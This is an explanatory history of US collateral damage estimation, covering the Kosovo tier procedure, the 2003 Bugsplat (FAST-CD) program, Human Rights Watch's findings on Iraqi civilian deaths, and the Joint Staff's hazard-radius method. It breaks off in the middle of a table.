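# The history of US collateral damage estimation software, from Bugsplat to automated targeting tools

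## What a collateral damage estimate is and how it was made before 2003

A collateral damage estimate (CDE) is a forecast of the harm a military strike will do to civilians and civilian objects near the target. US commanders use these estimates to choose weapons, to change or cancel attacks, and to decide how senior an official must approve an attack. Since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they have relied on software for much of this work, starting with a program nicknamed Bugsplat. Estimation predates this software, which still draws its weapons data from an office that dates from the Vietnam War.

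Collateral damage is unintended harm from an attack, as when a bomb meant for a command post destroys the house across the road. The Pentagon described it as damage to "sites intended to be protected" in *Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), a set of briefing slides. Even though the harm is unintended, a planner may know that people in the house will probably die, and the estimate gives that information to whoever approves the strike.

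The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the applicable law in *Computer Modelling in Collateral Damage*. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including when choosing weapons and methods.

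Because proportionality depends on *expected* harm, the law presupposes some kind of forecast. Brig. Gen. Charles Dunlap, the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, told The Seattle Times in *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) that projected civilian deaths do not by themselves rule out a target, since the military advantage may outweigh them. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* calls this weighing highly subjective, because it compares unlike things that are each hard to measure, and concludes that in practice the duty to take precautions protects civilians more than proportionality does.

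An estimate therefore sits among three questions, which are easy to run together:

- What will the weapon do physically? How far will blast and fragments carry, and which walls will fall?
- How many civilians will that hurt? The answer depends on who is there at that hour, and whether they are indoors.
- Is that much harm excessive, given what the strike is expected to gain?

Planners can use physics and test data to predict much of the physical damage from a strike. Forecasting casualties also requires an assumption about where people will be. Planners have used software for both, but commanders have continued to decide whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, because the law requires a judgment that measurement can't provide.

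A strike on a bridge in Serbia shows why a bomb's physical effect, the number of people near it and the risk worth accepting are separate questions. Lt. Gen. Michael Short commanded the air forces in NATO's 1999 campaign to drive Serbian forces out of Kosovo. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, he recounted that about fifty days in, two F-16s dropped laser-guided bombs on a bridge outside the city of Nis. They hit one stanchion each, and the bridge fell into the river, just as he had ordered. But it was a Saturday afternoon and market day, and about twenty civilians were on or near the bridge. NATO's leaders responded by allowing attacks on bridges only between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., and never on weekends, holidays or market days. The rule changed the number of people likely to be near the bombs but not the bombs' physical effect. Short objected that it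 made his crews predictable and multiplied the danger to them. A better count of the people on the bridge would not have settled whether fewer civilian deaths justified more risk to pilots, because that was a question of value.

### Weaponeering and the manuals

Planners call the choice of weapon, fuze, aimpoint and delivery method *weaponeering*. They make these choices to produce a particular effect on a target, but the choices also affect the damage to people and buildings nearby. To reduce that damage, a planner can use a smaller bomb or a delayed fuze, which lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes. A different aircraft or angle of attack may also help.

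All of this requires data on what weapons do. In the 1960s, the services published their own figures for non-nuclear air-to-surface weapons. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME), whose charter is dated 10 December 1968, was formed to "reconcile gaps and inaccuracies" in those figures, according to Thompson (2002) in *Test Data Supporting Training and Combat Operations*, a briefing on the group's work.

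The group's main products were the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sorts their contents into weapon characteristics (what the warhead does and how reliably it works), target vulnerability (how much of that effect a given target can withstand) and delivery accuracy (how close the weapon lands to where the crew aimed it). Roughly, the chance of destroying a target is the chance that the weapon functions times the chance that it lands close enough to do so. How close it must land depends on both the weapon and the target, so the group had to work through the combinations. Thompson estimated that it took about two years to get from intelligence on a target to a probability of damage, including building a geometric model of the target and studying its weak components.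 Commanders had identified some 660 targets for this analysis.

For decades the results came on paper. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) still cited the two-volume air-to-surface manual from December 1980. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Publications* (1996), a joint instruction from the Air Force, Army and Navy, assigned a steering committee to approve the data and an office at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma to distribute the manuals. Many were classified, and the office blanked out anything a customer had no authority or need to see.

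The manuals helped people work out how many bombs would destroy a target. Estimating harm to bystanders is a somewhat different problem. An attacker wants to know what a bomb will probably do, but the safety of someone down the street depends on what it might occasionally do, such as throw one fragment unusually far. The Air Force recognized this difference when considering the safety of friendly troops. It considered safe distances based on criteria for disabling enemy soldiers unsuitable for them, and planners had a separate document on the risk to friendly troops.

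The group's software addressed harm to civilians before Bugsplat was introduced. By August 2002, the group had moved its air-to-surface data onto CD-ROM, in a weaponeering program that included a Collateral Damage Module. Thompson still listed collateral damage assessment among the group's challenges. He also reminded his audience that the manuals were based on models and were only as credible as those models.

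### Circles, tiers and Dahlgren

The usual way to check for civilians was simpler. The Seattle Times reported that planners drew a circle around the target to represent the bomb's estimated blast and looked at what lay inside it. Anyone could do this quickly, but it meant assuming that a bomb does equal damage at equal distances in every direction, regardless of the angle at which it arrives or what stands in the way.

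By the time of the Kosovo campaign the US military had turned the circle into the opening move of a graded procedure. Officers and lawyers who took part in the campaign wrote about their work in *Legal and Ethical Lessons of NATO's Kosovo Campaign* (2002), a volume from the US Naval War College. The procedure had four tiers, and analysts moved up a tier only if the one below left a concern:

1. Analysts drew a circle 1,500 feet (about 460 meters) out from the boundary of the target. If nothing civilian lay inside, they stopped.
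2. They chose a particular munition and applied data on its fragments, which gave a smaller circle.
3. They added that munition's record of accuracy and the possibility of error, and worked out the probable extent of the damage.
4. If the risk still looked unacceptable and the target was valuable enough, specialists ran computer simulations.

Moving up could greatly reduce the area analyzed. A 1,500-foot radius around a single point covers about 66 hectares (160 acres). Halving the radius removes three quarters of that area, and the people who live there, from the analysis.

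The tiers mainly covered physical effects, including damage to structures and possible harm to people in the area. The simulations modeled fragments, breaking windows, collapsing buildings and ruptured eardrums. The tier analysis did not estimate how many people would be injured, but officials wanted a number, and the slides for senior decision-makers sometimes included a specific figure for expected civilian casualties.

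The Joint Warfare Analysis Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, did the Pentagon's most detailed work. According to the *Dahlgren Base Guide 2012* (2012), the center grew out of a small program office at the naval laboratory there, whose staff had answered a Pentagon request for help with the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. It remained a department of the laboratory until 1994. Thompson's briefing names the center as a user of the JTCG/ME's data for collateral damage assessment. Officials told The Seattle Times in early 2003 that a review at Dahlgren took at least four hours.

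Four hours is acceptable for a headquarters building that has been on a list for months, but far too long for a missile launcher that a pilot has just spotted on a road. The military calls planned attacks *deliberate targeting* and attacks on targets as they appear *dynamic targeting*. Before 2003, careful estimation was mostly done for deliberate targeting.

### Who reviewed the risky targets over Kosovo

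US European Command, the headquarters responsible for the American side of the campaign, put nearly 2,000 fixed targets through legal review. At first its staff passed files between offices by e-mail, fax and telephone, which was slow and caused errors. Later they met online most nights, using headsets and a shared picture of the target on the screen. For each target they discussed the link to a military effect, the likely civilian casualties and the collateral damage estimate, which took up most of the time.

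Most targets received American approval in the theater. Targets sent to the Pentagon included anything in Belgrade, the power grid, military industry, some other infrastructure, and targets with a high potential for collateral damage. There the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate did its own assessment, including the four tiers. The staff then rated the target's military significance, graded the collateral damage high, medium or low, and considered the risk that a weapon would stray. Some cases went on to the secretary of defense. Every four or five days, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took perhaps ten targets to the president, who could approve, reject or hold each one, or ask for more information.

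Accounts differ on how much the politicians decided. Short complained that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets, leaving only mobile ones to him. Defense Secretary William Cohen, quoted by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, said that NATO's military commanders received authority over entire classes of targets soon after the war began. He said that allied capitals and higher political authorities reviewed only certain sets, such as those in downtown Belgrade, in Montenegro, or "with a high likelihood of civilian casualties". Cohen's version fits the Pentagon's own procedure better. Short's frustration is still understandable, because he wanted to put pressure on Slobodan Milosevic and his ruling circle, and many of the targets for that purpose probably fell in the categories that politicians reviewed.

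An estimate could also set conditions on a target's approval. Officials approved a target at a certain tier of expected damage, which often limited the strike to one type of munition or certain hours of the day. If someone later changed the bomb, the expected damage might rise above the approved tier, and the target would lose its clearance. Staff therefore checked the strike list for the next two days line by line against the list of approvals, and occasionally found a mismatch. The later casualty cutoff value simplified this link between estimate and authority by setting a number above which a strike needs more senior approval.

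A low tier did not mean a target was worth bombing, though it was tempting to judge targets by tier alone. Short said that in the last ten days of the war he had orders to attack only targets with a potential for low collateral damage, and no guidance on how hitting them would affect Milosevic.

### The pressure for something better

Even with this review, NATO killed many civilians. In its report *Kosovo*, Human Rights Watch verified around 500 deaths, while the Yugoslav government claimed between 1,200 and 5,000. The group also authenticated three to four times as many incidents of collateral damage as the twenty to thirty that US officials had spoken of for the whole war. The Seattle Times reported that journalists and human-rights advocates had documented more than 800 civilians killed by US bombing in the first four months of the war in Afghanistan.

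Better estimates could have prevented only some of these deaths. Human Rights Watch found that seven of the particularly deadly incidents in the Kosovo campaign were attacks on convoys or transport links. In such attacks, much depended on whether the pilot had identified the target correctly. Short watched the tape of one convoy strike five times before he could see that the vehicles were tractors pulling wagons, while the pilot had one look, at 450 miles an hour and under fire. Planners also mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Serbian logistics headquarters, and NATO's bombs hit it precisely where they were aimed. A collateral damage estimate assumes *positive identification*, the US military's term for reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful military target.

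Civilian deaths had meanwhile become more politically damaging. In *Misfortunes of War* (2006), Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych of the research organization RAND wrote that concern about civilian deaths appeared to have grown among US officers and policymakers since the end of the Cold War, partly because officers and policymakers believed that such deaths reduced public support. Larson and Savych added that nobody had tested this belief empirically. In *Disappearing the Dead* (2004), Conetta argued that Americans were not especially intolerant of casualties when they accepted a war's purpose, but that a reliable consensus was harder to maintain for distant interventions without a Soviet enemy.

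Weapons had also become more accurate. Thompson gave the share of precision-guided munitions as 9 percent in the 1991 Gulf War, 35 percent in Kosovo and about 70 percent in Afghanistan. As more bombs hit their targets, who got hurt depended less on how far bombs missed and more on the reach and shape of the explosion, which a circle describes badly. Dahlgren could describe these better, but not quickly enough for a fleeting target.

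## Bugsplat and the damage footprint in the 2003 Iraq war

By late 2002 the specialists at Dahlgren had built the Fast Assessment Strike Tool–Collateral Damage (FAST-CD), a program that planning staffs could run themselves in minutes. It won approval a few months before the invasion of Iraq. Officers called it Bugsplat because the damage patterns it drew looked like squashed insects. According to DOT&E's *Live Fire Test & Evaluation* for fiscal year 2003, part of the money came from a program Congress had funded to find uses for simulation and training technology in weapons testing.

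### What the program drew

Bugsplat modeled a particular type and size of bomb, dropped by a particular aircraft from a given altitude. It also accounted for the terrain and objects at the point of impact, The Seattle Times reported. In briefings that spring, officials described these inputs and the resulting picture, but not the equations connecting them.

The picture was irregular because of how a bomb's fragments spread. A bomb's steel case is roughly a cylinder, and when it bursts, most of the fragments fly out at right angles to its length. If the bomb fell straight down, they would spread in a ring that a circle would describe fairly well, but most bombs arrive at a slant. Fragments from the underside then go into the ground close by, those from the top go up into the air, and those from the left and right sides travel a long way across the ground. The bomb's speed also carries the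 fragments forward. Aircraft and altitude matter because they affect how steeply and how fast the bomb comes in.

In *Coalition Targeting Procedures* (2003), a briefing for foreign reporters, Maj. Gen. Stanley McChrystal compared the resulting shape to bat wings. A senior official from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, had shown reporters a similar drawing two weeks before the invasion, in the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing On Targeting* (2003). In his example, the bomb came in from the southwest, and most of its effect went ahead of the flight path and to the sides. He called "bug splat" a "groupie term" for a mathematical process.

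The drawing showed where fragments were likely to go. The CENTCOM official said planners had other models for estimating casualties. Based on how far away a high-rise was, how many windows it had and how many people it could hold, they could estimate how many more casualties a strike might cause. He considered the process "pretty predictive" but "certainly not science".

The circle remained a quick first check after Bugsplat was introduced, and the irregular footprint was useful when something civilian lay inside the circle. Both officials began their examples with a circle, and Stars and Stripes' *Latest bombing technology helps reduce risk to Iraqi civilians*, written later, during the insurgency, quotes an Air Force targeteer whose four-tier analysis still started with one.

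### Changing the attack and running it again

The CENTCOM official gave the example of a military headquarters with housing, a hospital and a mosque nearby. A 2,000-pound bomb has about 90 percent of its effect within roughly 600 feet (180 meters), and all three civilian sites were within that distance. The planner had to change the attack until the sites were outside the affected area or the remaining risk was acceptable.

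The simplest change was to use a smaller weapon. A Hellfire missile, with a 40-pound warhead, might do damage out to only 60 or 70 feet, so the big bomb's circle covers roughly 85 times as much ground. A planner could also set the fuze to wait a few milliseconds, so that the bomb exploded inside the building or underground. The building or the ground then absorbs much of the blast and sends most of the rest upward, whereas nothing stops the fragments of a bomb that explodes in the air or on the surface.

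The planner could also move the footprint without shrinking it, by shifting the aimpoint to the far side of the building. Having the aircraft approach from another direction would rotate the footprint, so that the wings of the pattern pointed away from the mosque. A planner using only a circle would see no benefit in changing the approach, because a circle is the same in every direction.

The briefing slides, *Targeting and Collateral Damage*, add the time of attack to the list. Striking near a school at night doesn't change the damage footprint, but the children are not there. In the example, a combination of changes lowered the target's rating from high to low, although the CENTCOM official still expected nearby housing to lose some windows. McChrystal acknowledged that some real targets stayed in the high category whatever planners did. For those targets, commanders had to weigh the military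 need against the expected harm.

A Bugsplat run took five to ten minutes and a review at Dahlgren took at least four hours, so a planner could have tried at least 24 versions of an attack in the time one review took. During the Kosovo campaign, specialists had run computer simulations as the last of four tiers. With Bugsplat, the staff planning a strike could do much of this testing themselves and send Dahlgren only the cases that the software left unresolved.

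*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes the time-sensitive targeting team at the war's air operations center. Master Sgt. Douglas Frickey, its senior enlisted member, said the team used several kinds of computer models, which Stutz does not name. The team produced collateral damage estimates around the clock in the first two weeks of the war, when aircraft were flying 1,500 to almost 2,000 sorties a day. The only training available was on the job.

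Planning staffs, rather than specialists, now chose the inputs and judged whether the result made sense, often without formal training in where the model might go wrong. High estimates went up the chain of command, reportedly as far as the defense secretary if the figure passed thirty civilian casualties, so a planner who lowered an estimate could also keep senior officials from reviewing the target.

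### Why officials expected both fewer deaths and bigger bombs

Officials expected the program to help spare civilians. They also told The Seattle Times that it could embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have with cruder methods. Both predictions follow from a footprint that more accurately shows the area a bomb would damage.

Suppose a planner wants to drop a 2,000-pound bomb on a target 500 feet from a school. The school is inside the 600-foot circle, so a cautious planner picks a smaller weapon. But if the school is behind the bomb's line of flight, the footprint may miss it, and the planner can still use the 2,000-pound bomb. If the school is under one of the footprint's wings, the planner can see that attacking from another direction might spare it. A commander who would have bombed anyway can now do so with less harm.

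Whether fewer civilians die overall depends on how commanders use the improvement. They can keep the same bombs and targets, making strikes safer for civilians, or they can use it to justify bigger bombs and targets they would otherwise have avoided. Brig. Gen. Kelvin Coppock, intelligence director of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, seemed to be thinking of these additional targets when he said the program would let planners hit the facilities they wanted "with confidence" that they would cause no collateral damage.

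*Bugsplat*, a hostile 2003 column in the Village Voice, focused on the bigger bombs. It also quoted an Air Force web page that listed a "Bugsplat plot capability" among the features of the software crews used to plan bombing runs. It isn't clear whether this was FAST-CD itself or a related tool. Either way, the same Air Force software package plotted collateral damage and made the calculations for hitting the target.

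The crude circle also gave planners a margin for error, because it covered a lot of ground that the bomb would probably never reach. A tighter footprint reduces that margin, so it matters more if the bomb comes in at an unexpected angle or the model is wrong.

The CENTCOM official said that 7 to 10 percent of precision weapons missed, for instance because a guidance unit lost power or a fin locked. The war plan called for about 3,000 precision-guided bombs and missiles in the first two days, so at that rate 210 to 300 would miss. A footprint drawn around the intended aimpoint is of little use for predicting where those weapons would cause damage.

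### What Human Rights Watch found

Sarah Sewall, who was directing a Harvard study of civilian suffering in war, told The Seattle Times that using Bugsplat would be "learn as you go", because nobody had yet used it for actual targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) is the most useful public check on how the air war turned out.

The group sent three researchers to Iraq from 29 April to 1 June 2003. They visited ten cities, starting from a database of press reports about civilian casualties. At each site they looked for blast damage and weapon fragments, tried to interview soldiers who had fought there, and spoke to victims and witnesses. They recorded coordinates, took thousands of photographs, and went through thousands of medical records at more than a dozen hospitals. They managed to interview only one member of the Iraqi armed forces.

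This method suited their aim of finding out how civilians came to harm. They did not try to count all the dead or judge the military value of particular attacks. Because they went mainly where people had reported casualties, their cases can't be used to calculate an average death toll per strike. The cases also can't be used to isolate the effect of Bugsplat. Human Rights Watch refers only to a "computer model" that helped planners choose the weapon, fuze, attack angle and time of day.

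Bomb-damage models like Bugsplat could not have predicted most of the civilian deaths. Hospital records indicated that the ground war caused the vast majority of them. In al-Nasiriyya, where more than 400 civilians died, small-arms fire caused most of the casualties.

#### Preplanned targets

Human Rights Watch's *Preplanned Targets* concludes that strikes on fixed targets generally caused few civilian casualties. Planners had made collateral damage estimates for all of these targets, many months before the war according to a CENTCOM official.

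At some of the sites, planners appear to have adjusted the strikes to limit damage nearby. On 2 April, nine 2,000-pound bombs hit the Baghdad fairgrounds, which Iraqi intelligence had occupied, about 100 yards from a maternity hospital. One person in the street died and about 25 suffered minor injuries, mostly from glass. The researchers thought the attack angle had directed the blast and fragments away from the hospital, and they saw some evidence of delayed fuzes. In Basra and al-Nasiriyya, US aircraft destroyed the security directorate's headquarters with little or no damage to nearby prisons.

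The prediction about bigger bombs also had support. Human Rights Watch heard that a 5,000-pound bomb had struck the headquarters of the Baghdad Emergency Forces, a few hundred yards from an apartment complex. The apartment windows were still intact. The bomb was a penetrator, designed to bury itself before exploding, so planners could infer little from its weight about how far the damage would spread.

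Factors other than the software also limited collateral damage. The attackers used only precision-guided weapons on these targets, and often struck at night. The Iraqi government had put many of the buildings behind walls or in areas closed to civilians, and residents said officials had deserted the main palace complex days before the bombing. The techniques were also older than the program. The CENTCOM official described a strike in Kabul that destroyed the site of an al Qaeda meeting and left the buildings on three sides undamaged.

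A footprint also leaves out harm that can reach people nowhere near the explosion. In al-Nasiriyya, the United States attacked a transformer station with carbon fibers meant to disable it temporarily. The fibers started a fire, which together with a second attack cut the city's power for thirty days. The hospital director reported a water crisis and infections from contaminated water.

#### Strikes on Iraqi leaders

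Before the war, some experts doubted that Bugsplat would help much with sudden mobile targets such as missile launchers and vehicles. Attacks on these targets went better than they had in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch knew of only one report of aircraft mistakenly hitting a civilian vehicle, a bus on a bridge, but the serious problems came from quick strikes on people.

The United States launched fifty air strikes against Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes in detail and found that they had killed 42 civilians:

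| Strike | Intended target | Weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura farm, Baghdad, 20 March | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound bombs and up to forty cruise missiles | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra, 5 April | Ali Hassan al-Majid ("Chemical Ali") | Probably 500-pound laser-guided bombs | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad, 7 April | Saddam Hussein | Four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs | About 18 |
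| Al-Karrada, Baghdad, 7 or 8 April | Watban, Saddam Hussein's half-brother | Two bombs | 6 |

The full toll was probably higher. On 6 April, for example, four strikes on the town of al-Rashidiyya killed 43 civilians amid rumors that Saddam Hussein was in the area, but the researchers could not confirm who the target was.

Bugsplat could not have corrected the main error in these attacks, because such a program does not check whether a target like Saddam Hussein is at the aimpoint. A planner has to supply the aimpoint, and the program forecasts only what a bomb will do to the houses around it.

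CENTCOM took some of its aimpoints from intercepted calls on Thuraya satellite phones. The manufacturer said that the phones' positions were accurate only to within a radius of 100 meters. Half of the satellite-guided bombs dropped on al-Mansur should land within 13 meters of their aimpoint, so the area where the phone could have been was about 59 times larger than the area where half the bombs should land. In a dense neighborhood, the larger area includes many homes, and a planner could estimate the damage footprint correctly but center it on the wrong home.

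Human informants were supposed to narrow down the target's location, but they were apparently wrong as well. After the al-Mansur strike, McChrystal said the military had "a site of destruction where we wanted it to be" but no firm assessment of who had been there.

A wrong location also distorts the comparison between military advantage and civilian harm that the estimate is meant to support. If a leader has only a small chance of being in the house, the strike's expected military advantage shrinks accordingly, while the expected harm to the neighbors stays the same. Even if each strike had a 6 percent chance of success, fifty failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty, so the true chance was probably no higher. At 6 percent, strikes expected to kill ten civilians each would kill about 170 civilians for every leader killed.

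A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the estimate for al-Mansur was inadequate because of the time constraints. The whole operation took 45 minutes, including about 12 for the bomber to fly the mission. Bugsplat should have been able to run in that time, so its speed was probably not the main constraint. It takes longer to learn who lives in the surrounding houses and whether the tip is reliable. DOT&E nonetheless credited FAST-CD with helping commanders decide on "sensitive high-value targets" in Iraq, and reported work on a successor, Super FAST-CD, that would shorten decision times further.

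Basra seems to have been a different case. Human Rights Watch inferred that the estimate there had allowed for a high level of civilian damage, and that commanders may have accepted it because they placed such a high value on al-Majid, who survived the strike. The crater suggested a 500-pound bomb, which the group said was the smallest precision-guided weapon available, so planners may have had few ways left to reduce the damage. One bomb also appears to have missed and hit the road a few hundred meters away. If the inference is right, the estimate correctly predicted heavy civilian losses, and commanders accepted them.

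CENTCOM might have stopped the strikes sooner if it had checked their results. A senior CENTCOM official told Human Rights Watch that the command's process for assessing strikes afterward was "broken" and could not keep up with the battlefield. Human Rights Watch argued that proper assessment would have exposed the problem well before the fiftieth strike.

### Marc Garlasco's account

Marc Garlasco took part in the Basra strike and later investigated it. During the invasion he used Bugsplat at the Pentagon to analyze targets and reduce harm to civilians, according to Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem* (2008). He was chief of high-value targeting, according to NPR's *Assessing the Human Cost of Air Strikes in Iraq*. He watched the attack on al-Majid on live video from a Predator drone and recalled, "We cheered when the bomb went in."

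Days after Baghdad fell, he took a job with Human Rights Watch, and he soon visited the crater. He met a laborer who had lost seven family members in the house next door. Ten other neighbors had also died. Witnesses told him they had never seen al-Majid there.

His account helps explain why people in the Pentagon could think such a strike had gone well. The video showed a bomb hitting the intended house, but not who was inside or sheltering on either side. Garlasco told Mother Jones that hunting individuals with 2,000-pound bombs is much harder than people realize, which is a complaint more about the mission than the software.

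Garlasco was also investigating a campaign he had helped to plan, which gave him unusual knowledge and a personal stake. Human Rights Watch stated that its findings came only from work he did after joining the organization. Its report lists the Basra victims by name and age, so the death toll does not depend on his account.

His broader figures are harder to check. Wikipedia's *Marc Garlasco* quotes him telling *60 Minutes* that he had recommended fifty high-value targets, and that the strikes killed none of them but killed "a couple of hundred civilians at least". That civilian toll is compatible with Human Rights Watch's figure of 42 deaths from only four strikes, but it is a participant's rough recollection.

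### The name and the later slang

In 2003, "Bugsplat" meant a shape on a planner's screen, and the program modeled bombs dropped from crewed aircraft. The word is now better known as slang for a person killed by a drone. The Village Voice had already suggested in 2003 that the name might refer to people caught in explosions, but The Seattle Times and the CENTCOM official both connected it with the damage pattern.

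The evidence that the slang came from the program is thin. Harvard Political Review's *In Sight, in Mind* states that military slang adopted the simulator's name as a term for someone killed in a drone strike, but identifies no speaker, unit or date. *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch*, a book about drone warfare, cites memoirs in which former pilots compare killing people to hunting rats, pigeons, chickens and mice. It then calls the result "bugsplat", apparently as its own summary of this language. By 2015 the word was familiar enough to appear in the title of an academic essay, *God, the Pilot, and the Bugsplat* (Brady, 2015). The slang may well have come from the program, but drone crews watching people from far above could also have thought of the insect comparison independently.

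## Hazard radii, five levels and the casualty formula in the Joint Staff's method

Bugsplat quickly showed planners what one bomb might do, but not how much risk was too much, which cases needed a closer look, or when a staff had to ask a superior. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a standard procedure to cover these questions. Under this joint methodology, analysts check a planned strike against tables of distances, one level at a time. At the fifth and last level, they use a formula to estimate casualties. They can do the work with software, or with a printed table, an overhead image and a ruler.

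### The instruction and its versions

By August 2007 the procedure had its own manual, CJCSM 3160.01B. In February 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, instruction CJCSI 3160.01, replaced that manual and a separate policy on places that US forces must not attack. Stanley McChrystal, who had explained Bugsplat's bat-wing patterns to reporters in 2003, signed the instruction as director of the Joint Staff.

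The method was probably in use before the 2007 manual. The instruction recognized the training of analysts who had taken the course after 30 December 2005, including those taught by a traveling team from Central Command.

Version A followed in October 2012. Version B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, replaced it in December 2015. Defense Daily describes version C as classified and reports that Central Command has used it. Version D dates from 2021, and version E came later. The 2009 and 2015 texts are public, but neither contains the actual distances. The JTCG/ME publishes those on a classified network and revises them as new weapons data arrive.

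In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still listed Bugsplat, under its formal name FAST-CD, as one of two authorized tools. The other was the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (JADOCS), a program for coordinating strikes. They also let analysts apply the method without an automated tool. The list of the services' duties in the 2015 version no longer includes providing a standard tool and names neither program.

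Students spent four of the course's 40 hours on software, learning a "CDE Wizard" in JADOCS, according to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides. To graduate, they had to score at least 80 percent on the exam and produce casualty estimates within 10 percent of the approved answer. The casualty requirement tested whether different analysts would reach the same number, not whether that number matched the casualties in an actual strike.

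Graduates then had to satisfy the command they would work for, and the Joint Chiefs encouraged commands to pair them with an experienced analyst for at least 30 days.

### What goes into a radius

The method's basic measure is the *collateral effects radius*, formerly called the effective miss distance. It is the distance from a detonation within which a weapon's risk to civilians exceeds a set limit. The radius includes an allowance for aiming error. An analyst draws it around an aimpoint, or extends the target's outline by the same distance, and then searches the resulting *collateral hazard area* for anything civilian.

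To produce a radius, the JTCG/ME starts with the reach of a warhead's dominant hazard. Depending on the level and the fuze, this may be fragments, debris thrown out of the crater, or blast. It combines that reach with a total error, which has two parts:

- **Delivery error** is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 percent of the weapons should land.
- **Target-location error** is the radius of the circle around the recorded coordinates that should contain the real target 90 percent of the time.

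The total is the square root of the summed squares:

total error = √(delivery error² + target-location error²)

A hypothetical weapon with a delivery error of 6 meters, aimed at a target with a location error of 8 meters, has a total error of √(36 + 64) = 10 meters. Adding the two errors to get 14 meters would overstate the total, because they are rarely both large and in the same direction.

The larger error has the most effect on the total. In this example, halving the location error reduces the total to about 7.2 meters, compared with about 8.5 meters for halving the delivery error. Better guidance therefore reduces the total error only slightly when the target's position is uncertain.

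The tables use standard values for error rather than values for the particular strike. For guided weapons, the JTCG/ME cautiously assumes that each warhead has the least accurate guidance system it can have. But it also assumes that planners have precise coordinates for the target, which they sometimes lack. A radius based on precise coordinates would have been much too small for the 2003 strikes that Central Command aimed using satellite-phone positions.

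The hazard radius ends where the risk falls below a limit. At Levels 1 to 3, the limit is a 10 percent chance of serious or fatal wounds to a person standing on open, rolling ground in summer clothes. At Level 4, the limit is 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast. In both 2009 and 2015, the Joint Chiefs sometimes worded the Level 4 limit as less than 1 percent damage and sometimes as less than a 1 percent *probability* of damage, which is a different standard.

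The 10 percent limit concerns injuries to people, while Level 4's 1 percent limit concerns damage to buildings, so the lower percentage doesn't make Level 4 ten times safer. Level 4 protects people only indirectly. Its limit assumes that civilians are indoors, where a collapsing building is the main danger.

A person just outside the radius may still get hurt, and the limit does not account for how many people are there. If ten people stand just outside the radius and each independently has a 9 percent chance of a serious wound, the chance that the strike seriously wounds at least one of them is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61 percent. The real risk at that distance should usually be lower, because the JTCG/ME has allowed for aiming error and rounded the distances up.

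### From irregular shapes back to circles

Bugsplat produced irregular shapes, but the standard tables that came after it used circles again. Each radius is the largest hazard distance for a warhead, so the circle includes ground behind the bomb that few fragments may reach.

A standard radius leaves out some detail. A school is either inside the circle or outside it, whichever direction the bomb comes from. If it is inside, the planner has to change the weapon, fuze or aimpoint, or go on to the next level.

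In return, the method became easier to use and check. An analyst can draw a circle before anyone has planned the aircraft's route, and the circle stays valid if the route changes. Two analysts with the same table and aimpoint will draw the same circle, and a headquarters can verify it without running a model. The circle also restores some of the margin that a tight footprint removes, and its radius allows for ordinary misses.

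Commanders could still use more detailed pictures, but only as a supplement. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff required every estimate to use the standard radii and the approved ways of reducing damage. This seems to have ruled out relying on a reassuring FAST-CD footprint alone.

The direction of attack also remained part of the method. Bombs threw most of their effects forward and tended to land beyond their aimpoints, so the 2009 rules for Level 4 called for a heading that would carry a guided bomb away from nearby civilian buildings or parallel to them. A good heading reduced the danger but did not change the hazard radius.

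### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff boiled the 2009 method down to five questions, which someone must answer before attacking any target. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Can I positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's reach?
3. Can I reduce the harm by using a different weapon or method of attack, and still accomplish the mission?
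4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do I have to refer the decision to a higher command?

Level 1 deals with the first two questions, Levels 2 to 4 with the third, and Level 5 with the fourth and part of the fifth.

The hazard radii do not help answer the first question, whether the target has been correctly identified. Yet the Joint Chiefs noted that, according to recent feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. On that evidence, the most elaborate parts of the method addressed the causes of a minority of incidents.

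At Level 5, an analyst can answer the second half of the fifth question, whether to refer the decision upward, by comparing the casualty estimate with a number in the commander's orders. No step in the procedure answers the first half, which weighs the harm against the military advantage. The Joint Chiefs left the first half out when they introduced Level 5. Elsewhere in the instruction, they left that judgment to the commander, with the estimate as one input among several.

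### Levels 1 to 4

At the first four levels, a "high" rating usually means that something civilian is inside the hazard area, so the analyst has to continue to the next level. A "low" rating means the analyst can stop, as long as the strike follows that level's restrictions. Only Level 5 can produce a final rating of high.

| Level | What the analyst checks | What a low rating allows |
|---|---|---|
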